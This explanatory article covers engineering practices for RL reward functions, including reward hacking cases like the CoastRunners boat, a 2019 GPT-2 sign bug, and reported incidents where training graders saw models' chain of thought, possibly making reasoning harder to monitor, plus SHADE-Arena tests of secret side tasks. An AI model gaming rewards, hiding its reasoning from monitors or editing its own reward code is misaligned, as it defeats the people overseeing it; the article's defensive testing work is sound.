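# Software engineering for reward functions: modules, tests, verification and monitoring

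## What is a reward function, and why treat it as software?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the largest total numerical reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this reward, and it is usually written as code. Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that the reward most often comes from a human who explicitly programs a function from the agent's observations and actions to a reward. Like any other code, this function can have bugs, and even when it does exactly what its author wrote down, it can reward the wrong behavior.

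Software engineering for reward functions is the practice of guarding against both. Engineers split the reward into separately specified parts, test those parts, check them against written requirements, and monitor them while the agent learns and works. The practice began with robots and simulated cars. Parts of it now also apply to language models, because developers use rewards from compilers and unit tests to train models to write code, as Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*.

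Many researchers never have to write a reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most published work uses established benchmarks, which already include one. In a real application, somebody has to write the reward function, and Roy considers how they do it a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

### One drive, step by step

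In a simple example, a program has to drive a simulated car 300 metres down a straight road. The program is the agent. At each time step, here one second, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state (position, speed and distance to the vehicle ahead), and chooses an action, such as braking or steering left. One step later, it receives a reward and is in a new state. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same loop for agents in general. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. One attempt at the road is an episode, and the sequence of states, actions and rewards in it is a trajectory. A trajectory that the agent produces during training is also called a rollout.

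What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Designers usually discount later rewards, so that the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) puts it, and with γ near 0 little besides the next reward counts.

The choice of discount factor γ can change what the car learns. Suppose the reward is one point per metre gained and minus 50 for a collision, and the car drives for two seconds at 10 metres per second and then hits a stopped van. Its rewards are 10, 10 and −50. With γ = 0.9 the return is 10 + 9 − 40.5 = −21.5, which is worse than the zero it would get for staying parked. With γ = 0.3 the same rewards give a return of 10 + 3 − 4.5 = 8.5, so crashing beats staying parked. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned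 Reinforcement Learning Problems* therefore treats discounting as a source of misalignment in its own right.

### A driving reward in code

A slightly fuller version of this reward adds a penalty for jerky driving. In Python it takes a few lines:

```python
def reward(before, after):
    progress  = after.road_position - before.road_position     # metres
    collision = 1 if after.in_contact else 0
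    jolt      = abs(after.acceleration - before.acceleration)  # m/s²
    return 1.0 * progress - 50.0 * collision - 0.1 * jolt
```

Each of the three quantities is a reward term, or module, and the numbers in the last line are their weights. Rewards used in practice look similar. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the hand-made reward for the walker task in Gym-MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated bodies that learn to move. This reward combines survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort.

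Even these few lines can contain mistakes. A term may be missing: nothing here mentions traffic lights, so the car loses no points for driving through a red one. A weight may also be badly chosen. Suppose a stalled van blocks the road at 100 metres. A car that waits behind it for the rest of the episode collects 100 points, while a car that scrapes past, touching the van for a single time step, collects 300 − 50 = 250 (leaving aside discounting and the small penalty for jolts). The weight of 50 is too small to discourage the collision, even though it looked severe, because the car gains 200 points on the open road beyond the van.

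If a plus sign replaces a minus, the car earns 50 points for every second it touches something. Unit errors are harder to notice. If the simulator reports position in kilometres, the whole drive earns 0.3 points instead of 300. A car that pulls away and later brakes at an ordinary 2 m/s² loses 0.8 points because its acceleration changes by 8 m/s² in total, so the trip scores −0.5, less than staying parked. Inputs can also be incomplete. If `in_contact` reads only the front bumper, the car loses no points for scraping along the side of the van.

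The reward function may be right while the code around it is wrong. Suppose a wrapper between the function and the learner clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as some training setups do to keep learning stable. A crash then subtracts one point, the same amount that a second of driving at 10 metres per second adds.

### Two kinds of fault

These mistakes fall into two groups. In a specification fault, the code computes what the designer specified, but that is not what the designer wanted. In an implementation fault, the code does not compute what the designer specified. Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues (2018) describe both in *MOVEMO*, a process for engineering driving rewards with formal methods. They identify a gap between the designer's intention and the specification, and a further gap between the model of a reward function and its implementation.

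The stray plus sign is clearly an implementation fault, but the weight of 50 is harder to classify. If the written specification sets the collision penalty at 50 points, the code is correct and the specification is at fault. If the specification sets it at 500 and someone dropped a zero, the same line of code contains an implementation fault. Without a written specification, nobody can tell which of the two it is, only that the car drives badly. This is a large part of the reason to write reward specifications down.

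For the learner there is no difference. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much return follows from taking action a in state s, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and α is the learning rate. Suppose the estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and a collision ends the episode. Ignoring the other two terms, the first crash moves the estimate for the action that caused it to −25 under the correct sign and to +25 under the wrong one. The agent then tends to avoid that action in the first case and repeat it in the second. The designer's intention affects this update only through r, and other learning algorithms depend on the reward in the same way.

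Reward bugs are therefore usually hard to notice. A sorting routine with a faulty comparison returns a list that is visibly out of order. But developers usually judge training progress by average return, which the faulty reward code also computes. The return rises as the learner gets better at collecting the faulty reward, just as it would with a correct one. To find the bug, somebody has to look at the learner's behaviour or measure it independently of the reward.

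### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward without doing the intended task. The standard example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the score does not directly reward progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

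The game's scoring code worked as written, but its makers wrote it for people, who understand that the point of a race is to finish. OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark, assuming that the score reflected that goal, so the benchmark score alone would have made the boat appear to race better than humans.

Google DeepMind (2020) explains the boat as a case of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping is safe, meaning that it doesn't change which policy is best, when the added reward has the form Mallozzi and colleagues give, F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s). Here φ is a "potential", a number assigned to each state, such as the boat's progress around the course. If γ is 1, F sums to zero over any loop that ends in the state where it started, because every φ is added once and subtracted once. Shaping rewards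 that lack this form can change which policy is best, and the boat's did, because it was rewarded for three targets every time it circled the lagoon.

Patching a reward function after a problem appears does not always help. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt, and so may learn to disable its own vision. If its designers instead reward it for the act of cleaning up, it may learn to make a mess first.

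*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a designer can find a stand-in for the true goal that no policy can exploit. The paper calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if a policy change that raises the return under one can never lower the return under the other. It proves that, across all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some randomness), a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy the same way. If the set of policies is finite, however, useful unhackable pairs always exist. An engineer can therefore validate an imperfect reward over some range of behaviour, but has to state that range as part of the claim.

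### Why generality makes it worse

In some domains a crude reward is enough. Agents have learned Atari games and board games from little more than the score, as Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge. In other domains, a crude reward may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) argues that as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing reward mechanisms that bring out the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult.

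A more capable agent can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong reward. The right reward is also harder to write for such an agent, partly because designers think in scenarios. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observes that designers make sure the reward leads to the right behaviour in the training situations they have in mind. When the agent then meets a new type of terrain, optimising the same reward may lead to behaviour nobody wanted. As an agent's range widens, designers will have pictured a smaller share of the situations it can meet.

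General agents also tend to have several goals at once. Masud and colleagues give the example of programming, where correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete. Combining these goals into one number is difficult because they can have different scales, the result is sensitive to the weights, and the goals can conflict.

A newer reason is that an agent may be able to change the reward code itself. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the mechanism providing the reward is outside the agent's environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this need not be true for a generalist agent that works on computers, because the agent might act on the machine that stores the reward values. Unlike the simulated car, an agent with access to the file system may be able to edit `reward()`, although it would need a good understanding of computing to foresee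 that the edit would increase its reward.

Dewey's principle is an argument about a tendency and includes no measurements. Some readers take it as a reason to stop writing rewards by hand. Mathewson doubts that reinforcement learning can work in the real world if every new environment first needs a hand-defined reward. In response to the boat, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, from human feedback, or from many similar games, but warned that a reward extrapolated from other games could itself be faulty. These methods leave the designer less to specify, but there is still a lot of code between the learned judgement and the learner, with its own inputs, scales and signs.

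### Four activities

People usually design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does, adjust a weight and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines this practice. The engineering approach adds four activities, each with a counterpart in ordinary software work.

As in modular design, each term of a decomposed reward function gets its own specification, which states what the term measures, its inputs, its unit and its range. If a progress module should return about 10 for a second of normal driving but returns 0.01, it is immediately clear that the module is using kilometres instead of metres. The same mistake is much harder to see in the summed reward.

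Engineers can test a reward function with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code gives the expected result on a chosen input. For a reward function, the natural input is a short handwritten trajectory. An engineer could write one trajectory in which the car waits behind the stalled van and another in which it scrapes past, then require the waiting car to score higher. The function above fails this test, by 100 to 250, so the engineer can find the error before any training. However, the engineer has to think of the stalled van scenario to write the test.

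Verification borrows the written requirement from software engineering. Its strictest form is model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a stated property. Nobody has to think of each case, but somebody still has to think of the property. At 10 metres per second, the driving function satisfies the sensible-sounding requirement "Whenever the car is in contact with something, the reward is negative", since the reward in a moment of contact is at most 10 − 50 = −40. The car still learns to scrape past the van, because the requirement applies to single steps and the agent maximises the whole return.

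Monitoring comes from how engineers run live systems. A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a system and checks its events against a specification. Mallozzi and colleagues also have the monitor supply the reward. Simpler monitoring logs each reward term separately and records a measure of task performance that the reward does not use. For the car with the front-bumper sensor, that measure could be the simulator's damage record, which would keep growing while the collision term stayed at zero. For the boat, recording the number of finished races alongside the score would have been enough to reveal the problem.

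## Which faults in reward code have reached real training runs?

Companies rarely publish the bugs in their reward code, so the known cases are ones that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. People found some of these by auditing rollouts, and others are coding tests that accept wrong patches. Outsiders can trace two implementation faults from cause to consequence: a reversed sign at OpenAI in 2019, and an input that reached the reward code by mistake at Anthropic, which the company disclosed in 2026.

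### The reversed sign of 2019

The first case belongs to the early history of training language models on human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, to continue excerpts from books in a positive and happy tone. People looked at four continuations at a time and picked the best. From these choices the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to a continuation y of an excerpt x. The language model then learned from the reward

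R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the original. The number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model drifts toward whatever text the scorer rates highly. In a similar task that Ziegler and colleagues ran with no penalty, the continuations contained strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

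Then a refactor, a rewrite of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged, reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues remark that this would usually produce incoherent text. A minus sign in front of the whole of R turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled in that term. The team did not publish the faulty code, but their description fits the reward −r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], which rewards low scores and still penalises unnatural text.

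The output stayed fluent because only r was reversed. Under the correct reward, the best possible policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β). Reversing r changes the exponent to −r/β but leaves the factor ρ(y|x) in place, so text that the original model would almost never have written stays very rare. The table shows this calculation for four invented continuations, with β = 0.3.

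| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | After correct training | After the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50% | +1 | 96.6% | 0.08% |
| Neutral | 49.9% | 0 | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −3 | almost 0 | 97.7% |
| Gibberish | one in a trillion | −3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the bug had reversed the whole of R, gibberish would have scored higher than the explicit text. A model that always wrote the gibberish would have received 3 points from the reversed score and 0.3 × ln(10¹²) ≈ 8.3 for straying from the original model, a total of about 11.3, compared with 3 + 0.3 × ln(1000) ≈ 5.1 for always writing the explicit text.

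The explicit row is there because Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even where its sentiment was positive. The reward model therefore gave such text very low scores, which the reversed reward turned into the highest ones. The language model soon produced only such text, even from innocent openings.

The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only when training had finished. The average reward would not have warned them, and the KL divergence would have looked normal because the penalty was working. They suggested letting any labeller halt a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line. This helps only if labellers see what the current model writes. In some of the team's runs they did, but in others they rated only text from the original model. Both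 arrangements worked equally well for the happy continuations, so the natural choice is the simpler one, rating only the original model's text, even though no labeller would then see a fault and stop the run.

In runs that collected labels during training, the team already had the data for a better alarm. People compared the current model's text with the original model's, and the team recorded how often the current model won. Labels typically took about 30 minutes to arrive, according to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. A rule that stopped the run when the current model started losing most comparisons could have acted the same night, while everyone was asleep.

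### The one-line test

A test before training would have taken even less effort. It takes two continuations, one that everybody agrees is good and one that everybody agrees is bad, and checks that the good one gets a higher reward. In the code below, `logp` and `logp_ref` are the logarithms of the two probabilities, and `reward` is the complete function R.

```python
# the better text must earn more
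assert reward(prompt, cheerful, logp=-40, logp_ref=-40) > \
       reward(prompt, explicit, logp=-40, logp_ref=-40)

# drifting away from the original model must cost something
assert reward(prompt, cheerful, logp=-30, logp_ref=-40) < \
       reward(prompt, cheerful, logp=-40, logp_ref=-40)
```

Code with the 2019 bug fails the first assertion but passes the second, while code that reverses the whole reward fails both. An engineer who checked only that the model still wrote proper English would have missed the bug, because that check tests the second property, which the bug left intact.

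The reward model was sound, so a test of r(x, y) alone would have passed. The test has to check the number that the learner receives, after every weight, penalty and wrapper has been applied. Even then, it would miss a stray minus sign in the later code that turns rewards into updates. To catch that, an engineer can train a small model briefly on a known reward and check that the reward goes up. Ziegler and colleagues already had a suitable setup, built for another purpose, in which a 124-million-parameter model learned from an automatic sentiment classifier instead of from people. A short training run with it after each refactor would have shown the classifier's score falling.

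Sign errors are easy to make. The paper itself presents its formula for fitting the reward model as a loss, but omits the minus sign needed if training is to minimise it. The error is presumably in the text and not the code, since the reward models worked.

The same project had a specification fault that no sign test could have found. In a summarising task, labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying. The trained model copied whole sentences in 98% of cases on one set of news articles, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. A test could have exposed this fault only if its good example came from somebody who disagreed with the labellers.

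### Reasoning that reached the reward code

The second fault is harder to notice. Current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers check it, often with automatic monitors, for signs that the model is cheating or hiding something. This works only as long as the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good.

An agent filling in a spreadsheet might fail to find one of the figures, write in its reasoning that it will make the number up, and then do so. If the grader sees only the spreadsheet and doesn't detect the invented figure, it awards 1 point whatever the reasoning contains. If the grader also sees the reasoning, it awards 0, but it would award 1 to an agent that invented the same figure without writing down the plan. Training then rewards the agent with a full point for leaving the plan out of its reasoning. The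 specification must therefore require that the reward not depend on the reasoning at all.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April with the limited release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses a breach of this requirement. An error in a number of training environments (tasks packaged with the code that scores them) gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. It affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, in environments for operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases, a preference model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, had this access. The error also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

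Before training, Anthropic checked environments for reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward, and found numerous problems. During training it monitored episodes, and a key component of that monitoring flagged about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. But an extra input to a grader is neither a hack by the model nor an error in the instructions, and it may leave no trace in a single episode, so a check for it should examine the grader's input.

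In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. A result from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, is consistent with that concern. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the rise alone cannot show that the exposure was responsible.

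The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes later estimates from Anthropic's August 2026 report: 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The estimate for Mythos Preview had fallen, but the list of models had grown. In the quoted passage, Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after believing that almost all of them had been removed. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic now also believed that the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

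### How avoidable was it?

The sharpest criticism came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). Its main complaint is that the problem recurred. Anthropic had already found a separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood Research argues that the company should have reworked its process then. Reasoning had also reached the oversight signal in the older Opus 4, though apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. That case is hard to call an implementation fault, because the code had no clear requirement to violate.

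Redwood Research also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. The article does not treat the incidents as representative of how carefully the company does its safety work. One author guesses that accidental exposure is not the main reason Claude models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do. A model trained on its visible answers may carry habits from those answers into its reasoning, and fixing the reward code would not stop that.

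Redwood Research estimates that a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks enough to build a process that would catch such environments fairly reliably before training. These are outsiders' guesses, and Redwood calls its own account of what happened inside the company wild speculation. It imagines many groups writing environments in parallel, each able to make the same mistake, with nobody responsible for checking them all. If that is right, most of the work would be getting every group to use the check, since the check itself is small.

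### Testing that an input has no influence

The test that Redwood Research proposes is to take random trajectories, change the reasoning and nothing else, and see whether the reward moves.

```python
original = reward(task, reasoning, output)
changed  = reward(task, other_reasoning, output)
assert original == changed
```

The test only checks that the two numbers agree, so it can run on thousands of real episodes without anyone having to judge the correct reward for any of them. The same kind of test works for any input that a reward should ignore, such as the name of the model that produced an answer.

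A grader may give the same score to two bland pieces of reasoning and still react to a confession, so a careful tester would try several replacements: an empty text, the reasoning from another episode, a passage that admits to cheating, and one that insists the answer is correct. It also helps to insert a unique string into the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. This can show that the grader receives the reasoning even when the score doesn't change, which comparing rewards would miss.

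Graders that are language models complicate the comparison because they can give different scores to identical input. The tester has to distinguish the effect of seeing the reasoning from this noise, and a weak effect takes many comparisons to detect. Suppose scores run from one to ten with a standard deviation of 1 between repeated gradings, and seeing the reasoning shifts the score by one point in 1% of episodes. The average shift is 0.01. The difference between two gradings has a standard deviation of √2, so the shift reaches twice its standard error only after about 80,000 comparisons.

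Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI built an automatic scanner to detect when graders saw a model's reasoning. OpenAI ran it over past training runs and found that this had happened with several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and found no more difference than small changes to the grader's prompt produced. A separate measure of how well the reasoning could be monitored also stayed fairly constant.

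Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that little harm was done, enough to remove about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised. It also describes a case the comparison could miss. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes it only in those. That comes to 1.5 in every 100,000 trajectories (the review gives a figure ten times larger because of a multiplication error). Over a very large training run, even these few penalties might teach the model to stop mentioning the wish, while neither of OpenAI's measurements changed. Redwood Research thinks this kind of harm is unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

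Showing that the reasoning never reaches the grader is more dependable, because there is then no influence to measure. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is that automated graders do not see the reasoning. An engineer can enforce this in code by removing the reasoning before calling the reward function, and can use the inserted string to check that the removal works.

### How many episodes to check

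Redwood Research also suggests a simpler check, reading the exact input to the reward code in 100 random samples. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that none of n random episodes has the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in 8% of episodes and a sample of 100, that is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For a fault in 0.01% of episodes, a sample of 100 contains an affected episode only about 1% of the time. A 95% chance of including one requires 0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or about 30,000 episodes. As a rule of thumb for rare faults, a 95% chance requires about 3/p episodes.

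| Share of episodes | Case | Chance that 100 episodes include one | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August estimate | 99.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 94% | 110 |
| 1.4% | Opus 4.7 | 76% | 213 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 24% | about 1,100 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 fault | 1% | about 30,000 |

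The August figures weaken part of Redwood's argument. A hand audit of 100 samples would almost certainly have exposed the fault in Mythos Preview. But if the fault affected only 0.2% of the episodes for Opus 4.6, the same audit would have missed it about four times in five, and a few person-hours of auditing would probably not have been enough. An automated test could still easily have checked 1,500 episodes.

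The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises the fault whenever they see it. Redwood Research's estimate assumes that the auditor has been told to look for exposed reasoning. If the auditor overlooks half the affected episodes, the chance of missing a fault that occurs in 8% of episodes after checking 100 of them rises from 0.02% to about 1.7% (0.96¹⁰⁰).

Random sampling is a poor way to look for faults that cluster. If a fault touches 0.01% of all episodes but they all fall within the last 1% of training, then 1% of the episodes in that stretch contain it, and about 300 samples from there are as likely to catch it as 30,000 from the whole run. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the audit on such influential stretches. The Anthropic leak clustered by environment, because the mistake was in the environments' own code. For a fault like that, the efficient plan is to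 run the replacement test on a few episodes from every environment, however rarely training uses it, and to repeat the test whenever the environment's code changes. This also works before the first training run, when no representative sample of episodes exists.

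## How is a reward split into modules that can be specified separately?

Some tools let a designer write the whole reward as one table. In RLML, described in *Towards a Domain-Specific Modelling Environment for Reinforcement Learning* (Sinani, Salma and colleagues, 2024), the user lists the states of a task and sets the reward for each move from one state to another. In an example with six states, A to F, the agent earns 100 for moving into C from B or F and nothing for any other move, and the episode ends at C.

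RLML checks that the table has the right format and size, here six rows of six numbers. Suppose somebody types the 100 for B in the wrong column, so that the agent earns it for moving from B to A instead of from B to C. The table still passes the check, but an agent that starts at B can now earn more by going back and forth between A and B, collecting 100 on every second move, than by reaching C. RLML can't detect the mistake because the table contains only numbers and doesn't record that the designer wanted the agent to reach C, whereas a reward split into modules keeps the reason for each number next to it.

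### What a module needs

For the simulated car, the specification of the collision module could look like this:

```
name:         collision
purpose:      discourage contact with vehicles and roadside objects
inputs:       the simulator's contact reports, for all sides of the car
output:       1 while the car touches something, otherwise 0
weight:       -50, set in the configuration file
requirement:  R3, "The car does not touch anything on or beside the road"
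```

A module should have only one purpose. Yu, Wu and Ke point out in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* that a reward function as a whole has two, defining the goal and guiding the agent while it learns. A bonus for staying near the middle of the lane could serve either purpose. If driving in the middle is a requirement, the bonus has to stay, but if it only helps the agent stay on the road early in training, engineers can remove it once the agent drives well. The formula is the same in both cases, so whoever inherits the code needs a written record of the bonus's purpose.

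When each module's inputs are declared, a reviewer can find some faults by reading the specification. If the collision module listed only the front bumper as its input, a reviewer could see that it didn't meet a requirement about touching anything at all. The list also implies that nothing else should influence the module, which an engineer can check with the replacement test that Redwood Research proposed for leaked reasoning.

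A module's weight only makes sense together with the range of its output. If the output is 0 or 1, a weight of −50 subtracts 50 points for each step of contact. If a colleague replaces the yes-or-no signal with the force of the impact in newtons, a bump of 2,000 newtons subtracts 100,000 points. A check that the output stays within its stated range would fail at the first bump.

The weight belongs outside the module's code because engineers change it far more often than the code. They can then adjust it without touching anything they have already tested, and the adjustment appears in the version history as one changed number. The module's own tests never use the weight, so they remain valid when it changes but cannot detect a bad value.

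The last line links the module to a requirement. Engineers can use these links to find modules that serve no requirement, which may be left over from old experiments, and requirements that no module covers. The car's missing traffic-light term is easy to overlook in a formula, but a list of requirements would show "The car stops at red lights" with no module beside it.

### The reward manager in Isaac Lab

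Robotics frameworks already support some of this modularity. *Isaac Lab* (2025) presents a simulation framework of the same name for training robots. In its "manager-based" workflow, separate managers with clear interfaces handle the rewards, the observations, the conditions that end an episode, and so on. The framework includes a catalogue of tested term functions, and an engineer can switch a term on or off in the configuration.

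The definition of a reward term, in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.managers.manager_term_cfg*, has three fields: a function, a set of parameters for it, and a weight. Written in this style, and slightly simplified, the car's reward would be:

```python
rewards = {
    "progress":  RewardTerm(func=forward_speed, weight=1.0),
    "collision": RewardTerm(func=in_contact,    weight=-50.0,
                            params={"sides": "all"}),
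    "jolt":      RewardTerm(func=absolute_jerk, weight=-0.1),
}
```

At each step the reward manager calls every function, multiplies the result by its weight and adds up the products. According to its documentation, Isaac Lab also multiplies each weight by the length of the time step, Δt, so the reward for one step is

r = Δt · (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …)

This is why the progress function above returns speed, not distance. Moving at 10 metres per second for thirty seconds then earns 300 points, whether the simulator takes one step per second or fifty.

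The scaling keeps terms in balance when they measure something continuous, but it changes how much brief events count. A contact lasting one step loses the robot 50 points if the step is one second long, and 1 point if it is a fiftieth of a second. An engineer who shortens the simulation's time step could therefore remove most of the penalty for a brief touch without editing the reward. For the same reason, one-off rewards may need very large weights. URBAN-SIM's *Reward*, the documentation of a simulator whose terms have the same three parts, includes an example in which a wheeled robot's arrival at its destination has a weight of 2,000. If URBAN-SIM scales weights as Isaac Lab does, and arrival counts for a single step of a fiftieth of a second, the robot receives 40 points.

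The manager also keeps a running sum for each term and returns these sums when an episode ends, so an engineer can see how much of the total came from progress and how much from collisions. A similar framework, mjlab, can also record quantities that should not be part of the reward. mjlab's *Metrics* describes values such as tracking error or energy consumption that appear beside the reward curves but do not influence training.

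This structure adds little computing time. *Isaac Lab* compares the manager-based workflow with a "direct" one, in which a single class computes everything. On a task in which a four-legged robot walks over rough terrain, the direct version was on average 3.53% faster on one graphics card, and the gap became negligible with more simulated environments.

However, Isaac Lab does not enforce the whole specification. A reward term has no field for its range or for the requirement behind it, although the same source file gives observation terms fields for clipping and scaling. Every term function also receives the entire environment object as its first argument and can read anything in it. The parameters show how the function is configured, but a reviewer has to read the code to find out what it uses. A team that wants to record ranges, inputs and requirements has to do so itself, perhaps in comments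 backed by tests.

### Small conventions that matter

Similar frameworks can use different sign conventions for penalties. In mjlab's *Rewards*, negative weights turn terms into penalties, and the example gives joint torque a weight of −0.0001. EmbodiChain's *Reward Functors*, the documentation of another robot-learning framework, shows penalties with positive weights, such as 0.01 for large changes between actions, so the minus sign must be inside the function. If an engineer copies that function into mjlab and gives it a negative weight, as is the convention there, the two minus signs cancel and the robot is rewarded for jerky movement.

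A range check of "between −1 and 1" would miss the error. A check of "between −1 and 0" would at least record which convention the function follows, and testing the weighted term on one smooth movement and one jerky one would expose the error directly.

Weights also need their own record. Isaac Lab ignores a term whose weight is zero, so a module can pass all its tests and contribute nothing to the reward. Weights can also change during training, and Isaac Lab's *Curriculum Utilities* describes helper functions that modify them. The weight in the configuration file may then be correct only for the first part of the run, so explaining the agent's later behaviour requires a log of the weights as well as of the terms.

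### From goals to a formula

Isaac Lab provides a place for each module but no method for deciding which modules a task needs. *GO4RES*, a 2026 framework by Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, starts one step earlier, with goals in plain language. It adapts KAOS, an established requirements engineering method that breaks a system's goals down into a tree. The main example is a rover that learns to park. In the outline below, the number before each goal is its weight, and the right-hand column shows how its subgoals combine or which sensor measures it.

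```
G1  Park the rover autonomously                      AND
 |-- 1    G2  Park in an open spot                   AND
 |         |-- 1    G6   Align with the markings     side camera: angle
 |         |-- 1    G7   Centre in the spot          GPS: distance to target
 |-- 3    G3  Avoid collisions                       AND
 |         |-- 1    G8   Keep away from objects      OR (minimum)
 |         |         |-- 0.3  G10  All around        lidar: distance
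 |         |         |-- 1    G11  In front          radar: distance
 |         |-- 1    G9   Do not hit obstacles        bumper: pressure
 |-- 1    G4  Finish as soon as possible             clock: elapsed time
 |-- 0.5  G5  Find a spot with room for              lidar: vehicles near
              disabled parking                       the target
```

The designer starts at the top and splits each goal into subgoals until every goal at the bottom is one that a sensor can measure. Chan and colleagues separate functional goals, which are part of the task (such as avoiding collisions), from non-functional goals, which concern how well the rover performs it (such as finishing quickly). The distinction makes the tree easier to read but does not change the resulting formula.

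Each split is either an AND or an OR. In KAOS, an AND goal is satisfied only if all of its subgoals are, while one satisfied subgoal is enough for an OR goal. GO4RES turns an AND into a weighted sum of the subgoals' values. For an OR, the designer chooses whether to use the smallest or the largest subgoal value.

Each goal at the bottom of the tree has a utility function, a piece of code that turns a sensor reading into a number between 0 and 1. Engineers had already used such functions in goal trees to monitor running systems. GO4RES minimises these numbers by default, so 0 is the best value. Some readings should be maximised instead, such as the rover's distance from other objects. For these, GO4RES uses the complement, 1 minus the reading.

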